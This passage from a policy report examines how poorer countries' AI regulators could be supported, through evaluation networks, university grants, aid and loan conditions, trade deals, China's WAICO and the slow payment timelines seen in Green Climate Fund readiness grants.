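Membership of the network also gives Kenya access to colleagues and a chance to influence shared standards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes members sharing tools, guidance and discussion of unsolved problems, and mentions no grants or staff for poorer members. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper for the latest round, but Kenya did not, and writing one would be hard without a team of researchers. Kenya's data commissioner would benefit only if what the country learns in the network reaches that office too.

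*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to good practice, shows how far the network's work can help a regulator. It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another language model, grade the answers. It tells them to decide first what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it, that it isn't too easy or too hard, and that the model has not seen the answers in training. It also advises them to compare the software's grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

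That last check would be especially important in Hausa. The UN's scientific panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, so a language model might grade Hausa answers badly for the same reason that the chatbot wrote them badly. The authority would need Hausa speakers to find out, and the network does not provide money to pay them.

The guide does not cover how to build a new test, interpret the results, test AI agents (which carry out tasks using other software) or do red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a system's safeguards. A regulator needs some of this, because it may have to write its own questions, as evaluators in India did to include caste, and then decide whether a gap in results between two languages is large enough to count as discrimination.

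Two of the members' papers are more useful for that purpose. Singapore's covers testing a whole AI system, not only the model inside it, which is what a regulator investigating a lender would have to do. It also partly answers the criticism that safety institutes look only at the newest models, though advice on testing a system is not the same as checking one already in use. France's paper is about evaluators with little money. It recommends first settling which decision the test will inform, then starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worth paying for.

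In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), head of the Partnership on AI, wants to link the network with the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members come from many regions. Finlay argues that this would give a more global view of what to measure. The link could bring in languages and problems that the network's ten members overlook, but a country outside the network would still need its own people to do the measuring.

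### A shared network of centres

The UN-supported network of 27 centres is open to many more countries. Saudi Arabia and Kenya began the work after a recommendation by the UN's advisory body, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). After almost two years of preparation, the network formally started in Geneva on 5 July 2026, when institutions from twelve countries and the African Union signed its cooperation framework. The countries included Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Senegal.

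Most members are universities, research centres and civil society organisations, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG, 2026), which joined after Germany's foreign ministry nominated it. Members employ their own staff and share expertise, computing power, data sets, models and training materials. HIIG, for example, trains local experts to assess for themselves how an AI application affects society. Such an expert could be very useful to the Hausa-testing authority if the two knew about each other.

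The link between a centre and a regulator is the weak point, because a government can nominate a university with no connection to the data protection authority, and the authority may have no claim on the university's time. Much of the programme is also still to come, including the shared courses, wider access to computing and data, and academic exchanges that the members plan. At the launch, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called for more concrete and sustainable cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). António Guterres wants countries to become better at testing AI in their own settings, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). That would be a good project for the centres, though he was speaking about safety in general.

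It also matters who organises the network, because whoever drafts the rules and the first courses will have some influence on what officials in poorer countries learn. Members with paid staff to spare are best placed to volunteer for this work. Fudan University reports that its centre led the planning of an interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, and that it prepared the network together with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. The Saudi newspaper Okaz credits two Saudi bodies and Kenya with starting the network. Both accounts may be right about their own side's contribution.

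### Grants to local universities and think tanks

A foundation or aid agency could instead pay a university in the authority's own country to develop the Hausa test. The university would sign the contract and employ the researchers, and the authority would get their advice. The UN's scientific panel recommends writing test questions with native speakers, and a local university is a good place to find them, as well as statisticians. The authority could then reuse the questions to test the next lender.

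Several universities and civil society groups in Latin America already examine public-sector AI. GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, has worked with public bodies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen of their models for bias and transparency, and it publishes summaries of the cases. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires worked more independently, using the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta to reconstruct it. In Colombia, Fundación Karisma studied the country's social classification algorithm without seeing its data or code.

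In these cases, GobLab had the cooperation of the public bodies, while the other local researchers had to rely on public information. A regulator with the power to demand access could overcome this limit by appointing a university as its examiner, and the university could supply the skills that the regulator lacks. The two would need an agreement, because a foundation's grant to a university gives the regulator no right to direct the work.

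The other difficulty is money, because researchers tend to follow their next grant, and the authority loses its testers if that grant is for unrelated work such as crop diseases. A university may also be advising the ministry or company that the regulator wants to investigate. Still, its researchers are more likely than a visiting adviser to stay in the country, and they teach students whom the regulator might hire.

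UN bodies have some interest in this route. The safeguards initiative's programme at the 2025 General Assembly included eight research grants on subjects such as trust and consumer protection in digital public infrastructure. Gill told African think tanks that "we need a networked approach to capacity-building", according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*. He wanted them to share data and evidence and to monitor results in the same way. Shared test questions in African languages would fit this approach well, and regulators in several countries could use them.

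The table compares the routes from the regulator's side. The ratings are judgements based on how each route works, not measurements of results.

| Route | Speed | The regulator's control | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN pooled fund | Slow, because donors, UN bodies and a committee all have to agree | Low | Guidelines and indicators |
| Assessment and strategy advice | Months | Low to medium, because a ministry is usually the client | A diagnosis, and perhaps a strategy or a formal role |
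| Courses for officials | Weeks to months | Can choose who attends but rarely what they learn | Knowledge, for as long as the officials stay |
| Adviser inside the regulator | Fast if the donor has a candidate | High if the regulator directs the work | Whatever the adviser teaches or hands over |
| Partnership with a regulator or institute abroad | Slow to agree, quick to use afterwards | Medium, subject to the partner's time and priorities | Contacts and shared methods |
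| Network of centres | Slow so far, with almost two years of preparation | Low unless the national centre works with the regulator | Shared courses and data, if members maintain them |
| Local university or think tank | Months | Medium, or high with a direct agreement | Specialists and test questions in the country |

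## Conditions attached to grants, loans and trade deals

Someone usually has to meet a condition before money reaches a regulator, whatever route it takes. Conditionality means making aid or a loan depend on something the recipient does, before or after payment. Conditions range from keeping receipts to passing a law, and some of the most influential are not written in any contract.

### How conditions bind

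The table shows what each kind of condition could mean for the data protection authority that wants to test a lender's chatbot in Hausa.

| Condition | When it applies | Possible example | If nobody complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement before payment | Before the grant starts | The authority produces audited accounts | The grant never starts |
| Payment by results | After each agreed result | The authority hires ten staff | The next instalment stops |
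| Policy step for a bank loan | Before the bank pays the government | Parliament passes a data protection law | The finance ministry loses the money |
| Tied purchasing | When the recipient spends | The authority buys testing software from the donor's country | The donor refuses the expense |
| Debt relief for AI spending | Over several years | The government spends its repayments on AI instead | The creditor can demand the debt again |
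| Unwritten pressure | At any time | A draft law closely follows the donor's | Nothing formal, though the next deal may be harder to get |

The requirements a recipient must meet before payment mostly protect the funder's money. A funder reasonably wants to see accounts, a purchasing policy and an official who can sign for the grant. But a new regulator with six staff may fail these checks, while a UN agency or a consultancy passes easily. This is probably one reason so much support goes to other organisations first. Meeting the requirements also takes time.

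Tied aid restricts whom the recipient can pay. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has long estimated that tying raises the price of goods and services by 15 to 30 per cent. A tied grant of $1 million would buy what $770,000 to $870,000 could buy on the open market. In 2001 the main donor countries agreed to untie most aid to the least developed countries, but they left out free-standing technical cooperation, which covers the advice, training and visiting experts that make up most of the aid regulators receive.

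For a regulator, dependence on one supplier may be a worse problem than the price. If its staff learn to test chatbots with a company's software, the regulator will need a licence from that company after the grant ends and will find it awkward to investigate the company.

### Payment by results and the AIDS fund

Performance-based funding pays in instalments as the recipient reaches agreed results. The United Nations offers the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for AI. The fund ties payments to "the achievement of predefined targets and the proper use of funds". It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries.

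In the recipient country, a committee of officials, charities and people affected by the diseases writes a proposal, and an independent panel of health, development and finance experts reviews it. If the fund approves the grant, an organisation in the country, often the health ministry, signs the agreement and receives the first payment. It then reports against targets, such as the number of people on HIV treatment or the number of mosquito nets handed out. A firm hired by the fund in the country checks the figures before the fund decides on the next payment. An independent inspector general investigates suspected fraud.

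The fund sometimes stops paying. In August 2005 it suspended its grants to Uganda after a review found serious mismanagement in the health ministry unit that handled them. It lifted the suspension that November, after the government agreed to changes. A donor without such conditions might have kept paying or left for good.

The United Nations suggests copying most of this for AI. National committees would write capacity-building plans, AI experts would review them, and countries would receive money as they reached milestones. The UN thinks the approach would particularly suit AI strategies and building institutions.

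The comparison only partly holds for a regulator. One more patient on treatment is nearly always a good result, and a clinic's records can show it, but one more fine may be a mistake, and a court may take two years to decide whether it was. The AIDS fund is also much bigger, with its $65 billion averaging about $2.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the Global Fund for AI hopes to raise in total. It can afford local checkers and an inspector general, whereas verification could take up a noticeable share of a $2 million grant to a regulator.

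Reported results can be wrong in health programmes too. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they vaccinated. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared government reports with household surveys. Governments in 51 countries had reported about 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys indicated 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. This comparison was possible because surveyors regularly ask families about vaccines, but no one surveys households about whether an AI regulator has done its job.

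### An illustrative schedule for a regulator

Suppose a funder offers the data protection authority $2 million over four years, in five instalments. The amounts and dates below are invented, but the order is one a funder would naturally choose.

| Milestone | Month | Payment | Proof | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy published | 6 | $400,000 | A document on a website | A ministry |
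| Law passed | 18 | $500,000 | The official gazette | Parliament |
| Ten staff hired | 24 | $500,000 | Contracts and payroll | The authority and the finance ministry |
| First inspection | 33 | $300,000 | A case file, probably confidential | The authority, if it can get in |
| First enforced decision | 45 | $300,000 | An order, and evidence that the company obeyed it | The authority, the company and the courts |

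After two years the authority has collected $1.4 million, or 70 per cent of the grant, without opening a case. Even if it stopped there, it could look like a success in the funder's annual report because it would have a strategy, a law and ten employees.

A programme officer can confirm in five minutes that a strategy exists. To confirm that a regulator has enforced a decision, the same officer would have to read a confidential file, judge whether the company had really changed its system and wait for any appeal to finish. An officer who manages forty grants will therefore prefer milestones such as the existence of a strategy, and so will a minister who wants the money before an election, even if both are honest.

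If a funder paid at the end, for example $800,000 for the first enforced decision, the company under investigation could delay the regulator's income by appealing. The regulator would also have a good reason to investigate a small company that could not afford to fight. Paying for each fine would be worse, because the regulator would profit from finding companies guilty, and judges might throw out its decisions for that reason alone.

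A better payment schedule would probably pay most salaries in advance, give small amounts for the strategy and the law, and link the rest to a yearly check of how the authority handles cases. Independent reviewers could pick thirty closed complaints at random and check whether the authority had replied to the complainant, obtained the evidence, given reasons and confirmed that the company complied. The payment would not depend on who won. This would cost more than checking a website, and the law would have to let the reviewers see confidential files.

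Any version of payment by results has a timing problem, because the money arrives after the recipient has had to spend its own, which a regulator without a budget can't do. The authority in the table has to pay salaries from month 24 but earns no further payment until month 33. A quarter of the grant also depends on parliament, which isn't a party to the agreement.

### Loans and debt relief

Development banks can make a policy change a condition of a loan. The World Bank does this through development policy financing, which goes into a government's general budget. The bank and the government agree on a list of "prior actions", such as issuing a regulation, and the bank pays once the government has completed them. With another kind of loan, Program-for-Results, the bank pays as the government meets agreed indicators, much as the AIDS fund does.

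The bank's wording of the condition matters a lot. A cabinet can submit a data protection bill within weeks, and parliament can then ignore it. A law can come into force without anybody appointing a commissioner. The most useful wording for a regulator would require the commissioner to be in office and the budget to have arrived. Otherwise a government could complete its prior action, spend the whole loan on other things and leave the new authority without staff.

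A government can also reverse a reform after receiving the money for it. Paul Collier's *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) describes how Kenya received World Bank funding for the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years and reversed it each time. A legislature could just as easily amend a data protection law or cut the regulator's budget once a loan had arrived.

A bank can affect AI without asking a country to change its laws. The Inter-American Development Bank's ethics check for AI, for example, applies to individual projects. The check is easier to carry out than a legal reform and harder for a later government to reverse. It does not change the regulator, though a regulator could ask the bank for a copy of the assessment.

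Debt relief works in a similar way. Under the United Nations proposal for "debt-for-AI capacity swaps", a government that owed a creditor country $5 million a year for the next four years could spend that money on AI at home instead. Its total spending would not change. A government that had already stopped repaying would have to find an extra $5 million a year in cash.

The swap could have performance milestones, such as the UN's examples of a minimum of computing infrastructure, a specified number of trained AI professionals, and a national strategy by a given date. A country could reach all three without giving its regulator any money. If the computers came from companies in the creditor country, much of the cancelled debt would return there as sales. The UN says that swaps need safeguards to prevent "adverse outcomes", and a rule against tied purchasing would be a sensible one.

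### Whether conditions change policy

Researchers have studied the conditions attached to funding for decades, mostly in economic reforms rather than in support for regulators. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000) examined more than 200 reform programmes supported by World Bank loans. It relied on the bank's own evaluators, who judged that about a third had failed.

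A few domestic political facts, such as whether voters elected the government and how long it had been in power, correctly predicted the result about three-quarters of the time. Factors the bank controlled, such as the number of conditions and the staff time it put into a loan, made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for the bank working harder on difficult cases. If this also holds for AI, a funder would do better to look for governments that already want a regulator than to write stricter conditions for those that do not.

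Rewarding past performance may work somewhat better than funding promises of reform. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, gives large grants to poorer countries that score well on published indicators, including one for control of corruption. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2012) compared countries that stood to gain from the scheme with others, before and after its announcement, and found strong evidence that governments improved their control of corruption in anticipation. The effect weakened as governments became less certain about when the money would come and how much there would be. The incentive from a Global Fund for AI with an unknown budget could weaken in the same way.

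Georgia is a closer case because the condition concerned a data protection regulator. In 2013 the European Union (EU) gave Georgia a list of steps to complete before its citizens could travel to most of the EU without visas. The steps included setting up a working data protection authority as well as having a law, and the EU checked legislation and implementation in separate phases. Georgia appointed its first data protection inspector that year, and visa-free travel began in 2017. The condition seems to have worked, in that Georgia had a functioning office that ruled against government bodies.

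In December 2021, after several politically sensitive rulings, Georgia's parliament abolished the inspector's office, removed the inspector from her post and divided the work between two new agencies. The EU criticised the decision, but Georgians kept their visa-free travel at the time. Since the EU had already granted it, the only threat left was to withdraw it, which would have punished millions of travellers for something their parliament had done to one office.

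There is still a good case for conditions. Taxpayers in donor countries are entitled to know what happened to their money, and the Ugandan suspension shows that a funder can protect it. Conditions can also help people inside the recipient government. A data protection commissioner has a stronger argument for ten new posts if a grant will lapse unless the finance ministry fills them. A written condition is at least visible, so journalists and members of parliament can object to it.

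However, conditions can lead a government to produce whatever the funder measures. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call the result "isomorphic mimicry", meaning that an organisation copies the outward form of successful institutions without being able to do their work. A law that parliament passed to get a loan may also have few defenders when a company attacks it. Funders also weaken their own conditions, because their staff need to spend their budgets and rarely want to abandon a country.

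On balance, the evidence supports attaching a few conditions that the regulator wants anyway, such as filled posts and a protected budget, but not paying a reluctant government to pass an AI law.

### American exports and trade deals

Donor governments have interests of their own, and American officials state theirs openly. The American AI Exports Program, which began taking applications in April 2026, invites groups of companies to assemble complete packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. In its Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department describes a "menu of priority AI export packages" that the government will promote abroad. One purpose is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce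 Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). William Kimmitt, the American under secretary of commerce for international trade, said he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

The U.S. Department of Commerce, which now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in the programme's name, announced its first choices in November. It selected 33 groups from 78 applications, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Selection does not bring an export contract, but the department promises the chosen groups priority access to federal financing, and American officials will show the menu to foreign buyers. Groups can also take a second route by forming around a particular deal and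 supplying only the parts it needs.

None of these published terms requires a buyer to change its AI law, so any influence on regulation would be indirect. Financing that a ministry can use only for an American package works much like tied aid, even if it is a commercial loan. A ministry that bought everything from the chips to the applications would find it expensive to switch, and might not welcome its data protection authority finding a fault. The programme is too new to have produced cases, so this is an inference from how such purchases work.

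The American government also controls who can buy advanced chips. On 16 November, the day the department named the 33 groups, TechCrunch reported a rule extending licence requirements for these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on both announcements. Groups in the export programme get priority when they apply for licences, so a buyer in Brazil has a practical reason to buy from one of them. The rule concerns access to computing power by Chinese and other restricted companies, and nothing in the reported terms links licences to a country's AI regulation. Brazil might still have a reason to avoid annoying Washington with a strict AI law.

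The limits in trade agreements are much easier to document. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, stops each country from demanding access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling software. A regulator can still require access for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A Mexican regulator could therefore examine a lender's algorithm after a complaint, but Mexico could not make every American or Canadian supplier hand over its code before launch, as a licensing system might require.

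More recent deals interfered further in regulators' work. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed, in a joint statement with the United States on tariffs, to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection under Indonesian law. A data protection authority would normally make that judgement after studying American law, but Indonesia had not yet set up the agency that a 2022 law requires. In October 2025 Malaysia promised, in another tariff deal, not to make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund. The fund was not meant for AI regulation, but a levy on the industry is one of the few ways a government could pay for a regulator without aid.

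These promises were made in return for lower tariffs, so they may last only as long as the tariff arrangements do. They are still a government's written commitments to give up regulatory choices, which is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between two laws.

### The European market and its AI law

The EU's main source of influence is the size of its market. Its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems that could do the most harm, applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there. A Kenyan company that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German employer has to comply, whatever Kenyan law requires. The company may then ask Kenya's parliament for similar rules so that it doesn't have to follow two sets. This is called the Brussels effect, and it can happen without the EU putting any direct pressure on Kenya's government.

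In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University's AI governance centre, Cai and Guan (2026) describe such rules as putting pressure on governments that lack the money, technology and institutions to choose freely. They argue that many small island states and other countries with little capacity depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A ministry with few lawyers and little time is likely to use a template even if no grant, loan or trade deal requires it.

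Their argument about the constraint seems right, though they apply it unevenly. They write of a potential Brussels effect and of American power over chips and models, but credit China with "an alternative cooperative narrative". The centre trains officials from poorer countries, so it has a stake in how people see China's offer.

EU data protection law gives other countries a written incentive to maintain an independent regulator. The EU allows companies to send personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and one of the legal tests is the "existence and effective functioning of one or more independent supervisory authorities". The reward is access to data rather than aid, but it is better designed than most of the grant milestones above because it depends on a working regulator. The EU can also withdraw it, and must review the decision at least every four years.

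The AI Act has no equivalent system for approving a country's AI rules. A government that copies the whole act gains no special access for its companies, which must still comply with the original. This weakens the claim that the EU forces poorer countries to adopt its AI law. Legislators may copy it because it is long, detailed and free. But European aid agencies also pay for training and advice, and an official who has drafted impact assessments on a German-funded course will probably draft them the same way at home. The EU now sells technology alongside its rules, and its international digital strategy of June 2025 offers partner countries a package of European public and private investment that includes AI.

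Both explanations predict a law that resembles the AI Act. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the drafts, the consultants' contracts and the letters between ministries, and governments seldom publish these.

### China's training offer and its new organisation

China has combined training, technology and diplomacy in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which opened for membership in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) reports that five more countries, including Viet Nam and Togo, signed at a meeting on 31 July, and that Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy,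 adds Dominica and counts 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Thirteen of them are in Africa, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa.

WAICO will have an elected or appointed council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, but by the summer it had not settled its leadership. Its first priority is capacity-building, through policy exchanges, training, technological cooperation and joint research. It also plans to match countries that need AI with suppliers. The Chinese ministry's account of the founding agreement mentions no budget, and Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies noted in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about its funding.

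The clearest pledge came from Xi Jinping, who promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided these equally among WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year, but the offer is for developing countries in general and covers AI as a whole, not only its regulation. Even two places a year could be valuable to a data protection authority with ten staff, though they would not cover the trainees' salaries after they returned home.

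The published descriptions of WAICO contain no requirement to adopt Chinese law or buy Chinese systems, but they do include a role in setting rules. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the harmonisation of technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Whoever writes the standard for testing a chatbot decides much of what a regulator will look for. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape these standards together or end up adopting Chinese ones.

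The experts CEIAS consulted disagree about how China's influence would work. Michael Caster, of the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, expects WAICO to make China's state-centred approach seem normal by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Members could then promote that approach in other forums. Blablová thinks it is a mistake to start with rules, because so far WAICO mostly seems to group together projects China already runs with individual countries. She thinks norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She also suggests that China may look like the more predictable partner while American policy keeps changing.

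Both accounts are forecasts, since WAICO has existed for only a few months. Blablová's seems more likely in the short run, because a ministry can adopt a cheap Chinese model long before a new organisation agrees on a standard. Many Chinese companies let anyone download and adapt their models, so a regulator can test them on its own computers without asking permission, which it cannot do with closed American systems. The economist Alicia García Herrero doubts that this approach is profitable, so new versions may not always be free.

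Membership of WAICO is weak evidence of influence. Kazakhstan and Viet Nam passed their AI laws in 2025, before WAICO existed. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the network of safety institutes that the United States first chaired. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are also members, and all three now need American licences for advanced chips. Governments like these seem to be collecting offers from several powers, which gives them some room to refuse terms they dislike.

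Governments have the most room to negotiate before they sign. Cai and Guan recommend putting "non-lock-in" clauses into cooperation agreements, which makes sense for Chinese deals as well as American and European ones. A useful clause would let the government change suppliers and take its data with it, and would let its own regulator test the system. The data protection authority would have to know about the negotiations to ask for such a clause, but ministries often buy technology first and tell the regulator afterwards.

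## Why support arrives late

Even after a funder and a regulator agree on every condition, a year can pass before anyone starts work. The table shows the steps from a donor's promise of money to the first new employee at the data protection authority that wants to test a lender's chatbot in Hausa.

| Step | What has to happen | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A minister announces a sum | Parliament still has to vote for the money, often one year at a time |
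| Legal agreement | The donor signs a contract with the fund | Lawyers negotiate, and budgets change in the meantime |
| Call for proposals | The fund publishes its rules and forms | Donors and staff first have to agree on what the money is for |
| Application | The authority writes a plan and a budget | It has few staff and may need a ministry's signature |
| Review | The fund checks the plan and asks for changes | Several departments comment, and the authority has to reply |
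| Grant agreement | The fund and the recipient sign | Government lawyers compare the contract with national law |
| First payment | The fund sends the money | Staff check signatures, bank details and unmet conditions |
| Hiring or procurement | The authority fills posts or buys services | Candidates are scarce and public hiring rules are slow |

Support for AI regulators is too new for there to be reliable data on how long these steps take. The closest measured case is the Readiness programme of the Green Climate Fund (GCF), an international fund that pays for climate projects in developing countries. Since 2014 the programme has helped governments set up and train a national authority, the office that deals with the fund and must agree to its projects in the country. For most of that time, a country could receive up to $1 million a year, including $300,000 for the authority itself, and up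 to $3 million for planning how to adapt to climate change.

An AI regulator would probably face similar paperwork and trouble finding specialists. Its work would be harder because it would have to investigate unwilling companies, while a climate authority mostly coordinates other organisations.

### How long the grants took

The Green Climate Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit has completed two studies of the programme and is working on a third. The first, *Independent Evaluation of the Green Climate Fund's Readiness and Preparatory Support Programme* (2018), drew on 362 interviews, nine country case studies and a survey that 40 national authorities answered. It also measured the time between a country's application for a grant and the first payment. The median was 422 days for applications made in 2015, 254 days for 2016 and 172 days for 2017.

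The last figure is probably too low. The evaluators' payment records ended in July 2018, so the median excludes the slowest applications from late 2017, which were still waiting then. Even so, the programme had clearly become faster.

The second study, the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *Independent Evaluation of the GCF's Readiness and Preparatory Support Programme* (2023), covered 707 grants in 142 countries, worth about $519 million. It drew on more than 150 interviews, eight detailed country studies and 57 survey replies. For the 588 grants with complete dates, the average time until the grant took legal effect was 423 days for applications made up to 2019 and 290 days for later ones.

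These figures are averages, which a few very slow grants can push up, and the period they measure ends before the first payment. They therefore can't be compared directly with the medians from 2018, and they don't show that the programme slowed down after 2017.

### Where the time went

Some of the delay occurs before any country can apply. Donors to the Green Climate Fund confirm their pledges in signed agreements, but they may still cut them. In its *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), the GCF Observer Network, made up of civil society groups that follow the fund's board, reported a "massive cut" by one contributor to a confirmed pledge. The network said this was the first such cut in the fund's history.

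Once a fund has money, it needs rules for spending it. The Green Climate Fund (GCF) began the current strategy for its Readiness programme in 2024, but staff kept using the old forms and procedures until the middle of 2025. When the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit published its interim report, *Independent Evaluation of the GCF's Readiness and Preparatory Support Programme 2024–2027*, in July 2026, the fund had approved about 20 grants under the new strategy, two and a half years into a four-year plan. The proposed Global Fund for AI would have to write its first rules without the GCF's decade of experience.

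The published timings also leave out the time a country spends writing its application, because they start only when it is submitted. The fund has eight regional desks, each with three staff, to help applicants. It published a new guide for applicants in April 2023 only in English, and the French, Spanish and Arabic versions followed in August. One national authority reportedly translated parts of the guide so that colleagues could work together. In the 2023 evaluation's survey, 42 per cent of respondents named the long and complex application process as an obstacle.

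Applications made to the fund after 2019 took an average of about 32 weeks to reach approval. Under the fund's 2020 guidebook, staff had 10 working days to check that an application was complete, 35 to comment on it, and 10 to prepare the country's revised version for an internal committee, which had 5 to decide. These limits add up to 60 working days, or twelve weeks. Some of the difference is time that countries spent answering comments, so the fund is not responsible for all of it.

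The fund's budget rules made the queue worse. A country lost its allowance for the year if the fund had not approved its application by 31 December, so many countries applied at about the same time. In 2021 one country lost $800,000 because, according to the organisation running its grant, the fund had too few staff to finish the review. The fund later moved the deadline to March. According to GCFWatch's *UPDATES*, the fund's director, Mafalda Duarte, has since told the board that the annual cap is gone.

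Legal work delayed grants after approval. For applications from 2015, the median time between approval and a legally effective grant was 293 days. Government lawyers had to confirm that the contract complied with national law, and an authority that wanted to receive the money needed its own bank account. The fund largely removed this delay for some recipients by using framework agreements, which are standing contracts that cover all of an organisation's future grants. Under these agreements, the median time between approval and legal effect was six days. The whole process up to the first payment took a median of 195 days with an agreement and 306 days without one.

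All seven organisations that had framework agreements in 2018 were international or regional, including UNDP and Germany's development agency. Grants run by international organisations reached their first payment in a median of 190 days, compared with 295 days for those run by national authorities. A government that needed money quickly therefore had a good reason to let a UN agency run the grant, even if it wanted its own office to learn how to manage one.

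By 2023 the advantage of framework agreements was less clear. In almost every year, the fund took longer to approve grants under these agreements than grants with individual contracts. Fund staff suggested that some organisations proposed arrangements that did not match their agreements, which led to negotiations before approval. Three such grants for Africa took more than 1,000 days to approve. The agreements still removed a step after approval, but some of the negotiation seems to have moved to an earlier stage.

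Payments could also be slow. By May 2018 the programme had committed $99.7 million but paid out only $25.7 million in country grants. Five years later, the evaluators found that late payments had stalled work in several of the countries they studied. By then, the fund had handed part of the administration to UNOPS, the UN's project services agency, under a contract that took four years to negotiate. Most recipients in a 2023 survey were satisfied with UNOPS. The Green Climate Fund (2026) reported in June that an initiative to support "more timely and efficient delivery" was still under way.

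### From money to people

Most organisations running Readiness grants cannot start looking for people until the first payment arrives, and finding a suitable consultant can take five or six months of a twelve-month grant. Many countries have few local specialists, and international consultants often cost more than the budget allows. Moving more than 20 per cent of a budget category requires approval, which takes more time. Around 61 per cent of grants in African countries involved a request for an extension, and the average extension there was 11.4 months.

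Readiness money cannot pay for staff in the recipient country, so the last step in the table might never happen. The authority would instead get consultants or an expert employed by somebody else. In Mexico and Côte d'Ivoire, the organisation running the grant placed a member of its own staff in the national authority, which added capacity without adding a government post.

An AI regulator that was allowed to hire could still struggle to fill a post quickly. A finance ministry might have to create the post first, and civil service pay may be too low to attract someone who can test a language model. The regulator also needs people who know Hausa, so there could be very few candidates. It could save months by getting the post approved and drafting the advertisement while the fund reviews its application.

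### Weak institutions and lasting results

In 2018 the least developed countries waited a median of 216 days for their first payment, about the same as the 221 days for countries outside the fund's priority groups (the least developed countries, small island states and African countries). The later evaluation measured the average time to approval instead. For applications after 2019, it found that approval took 302 days for the least developed countries in Africa and 185 days for countries outside the priority groups.

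The fund reviewed applications in the order they arrived and asked all countries for much the same documents. This favours governments that already know the forms. The least developed countries received an average of $3.3 million each, compared with $4.2 million for countries outside the priority groups. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit also drew on data from five countries with especially weak institutions: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Iraq, Mali and Yemen. It recommended adapting requirements to vulnerable countries and allowing more flexibility once a grant has started.

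In completed grants, the programme's recipients achieved about 90 per cent of the results planned for national authorities, such as trained staff and working decision procedures. Some of these results lasted. Belize's authority, for example, grew from one person in 2017 to a department with three units in 2023, although the evaluators credit the programme with only part of this growth.

The benefits of training were less lasting. Most case studies reported that trained staff had left and taken their knowledge with them. Some authorities wanted to train the replacements, but the fund resisted requests that seemed to repeat basic courses because it wanted to move on to project development. The 2018 evaluators had already found that the programme worked less well in its priority countries in nearly every respect. An AI regulator in a poor country could therefore wait longer for training and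 lose the benefits sooner.

The 2026 interim report describes delays and fragile capacity as lasting conditions that new forms and procedures may not change. It is weaker evidence than the two full evaluations because it relies mainly on earlier documents and has no new processing times or final conclusions. The evaluators started from an AI-assisted summary and checked its significant claims against the original documents where possible. They used about 20 interviews from 2026 to see which of the old problems still concerned people.

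### What AI does during the wait

Delay matters more for AI than for many other subjects because the technology may change between the application and the first payment. One measure of this change is task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an AI system can usually complete. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly with software tasks. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that task length was doubling every 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

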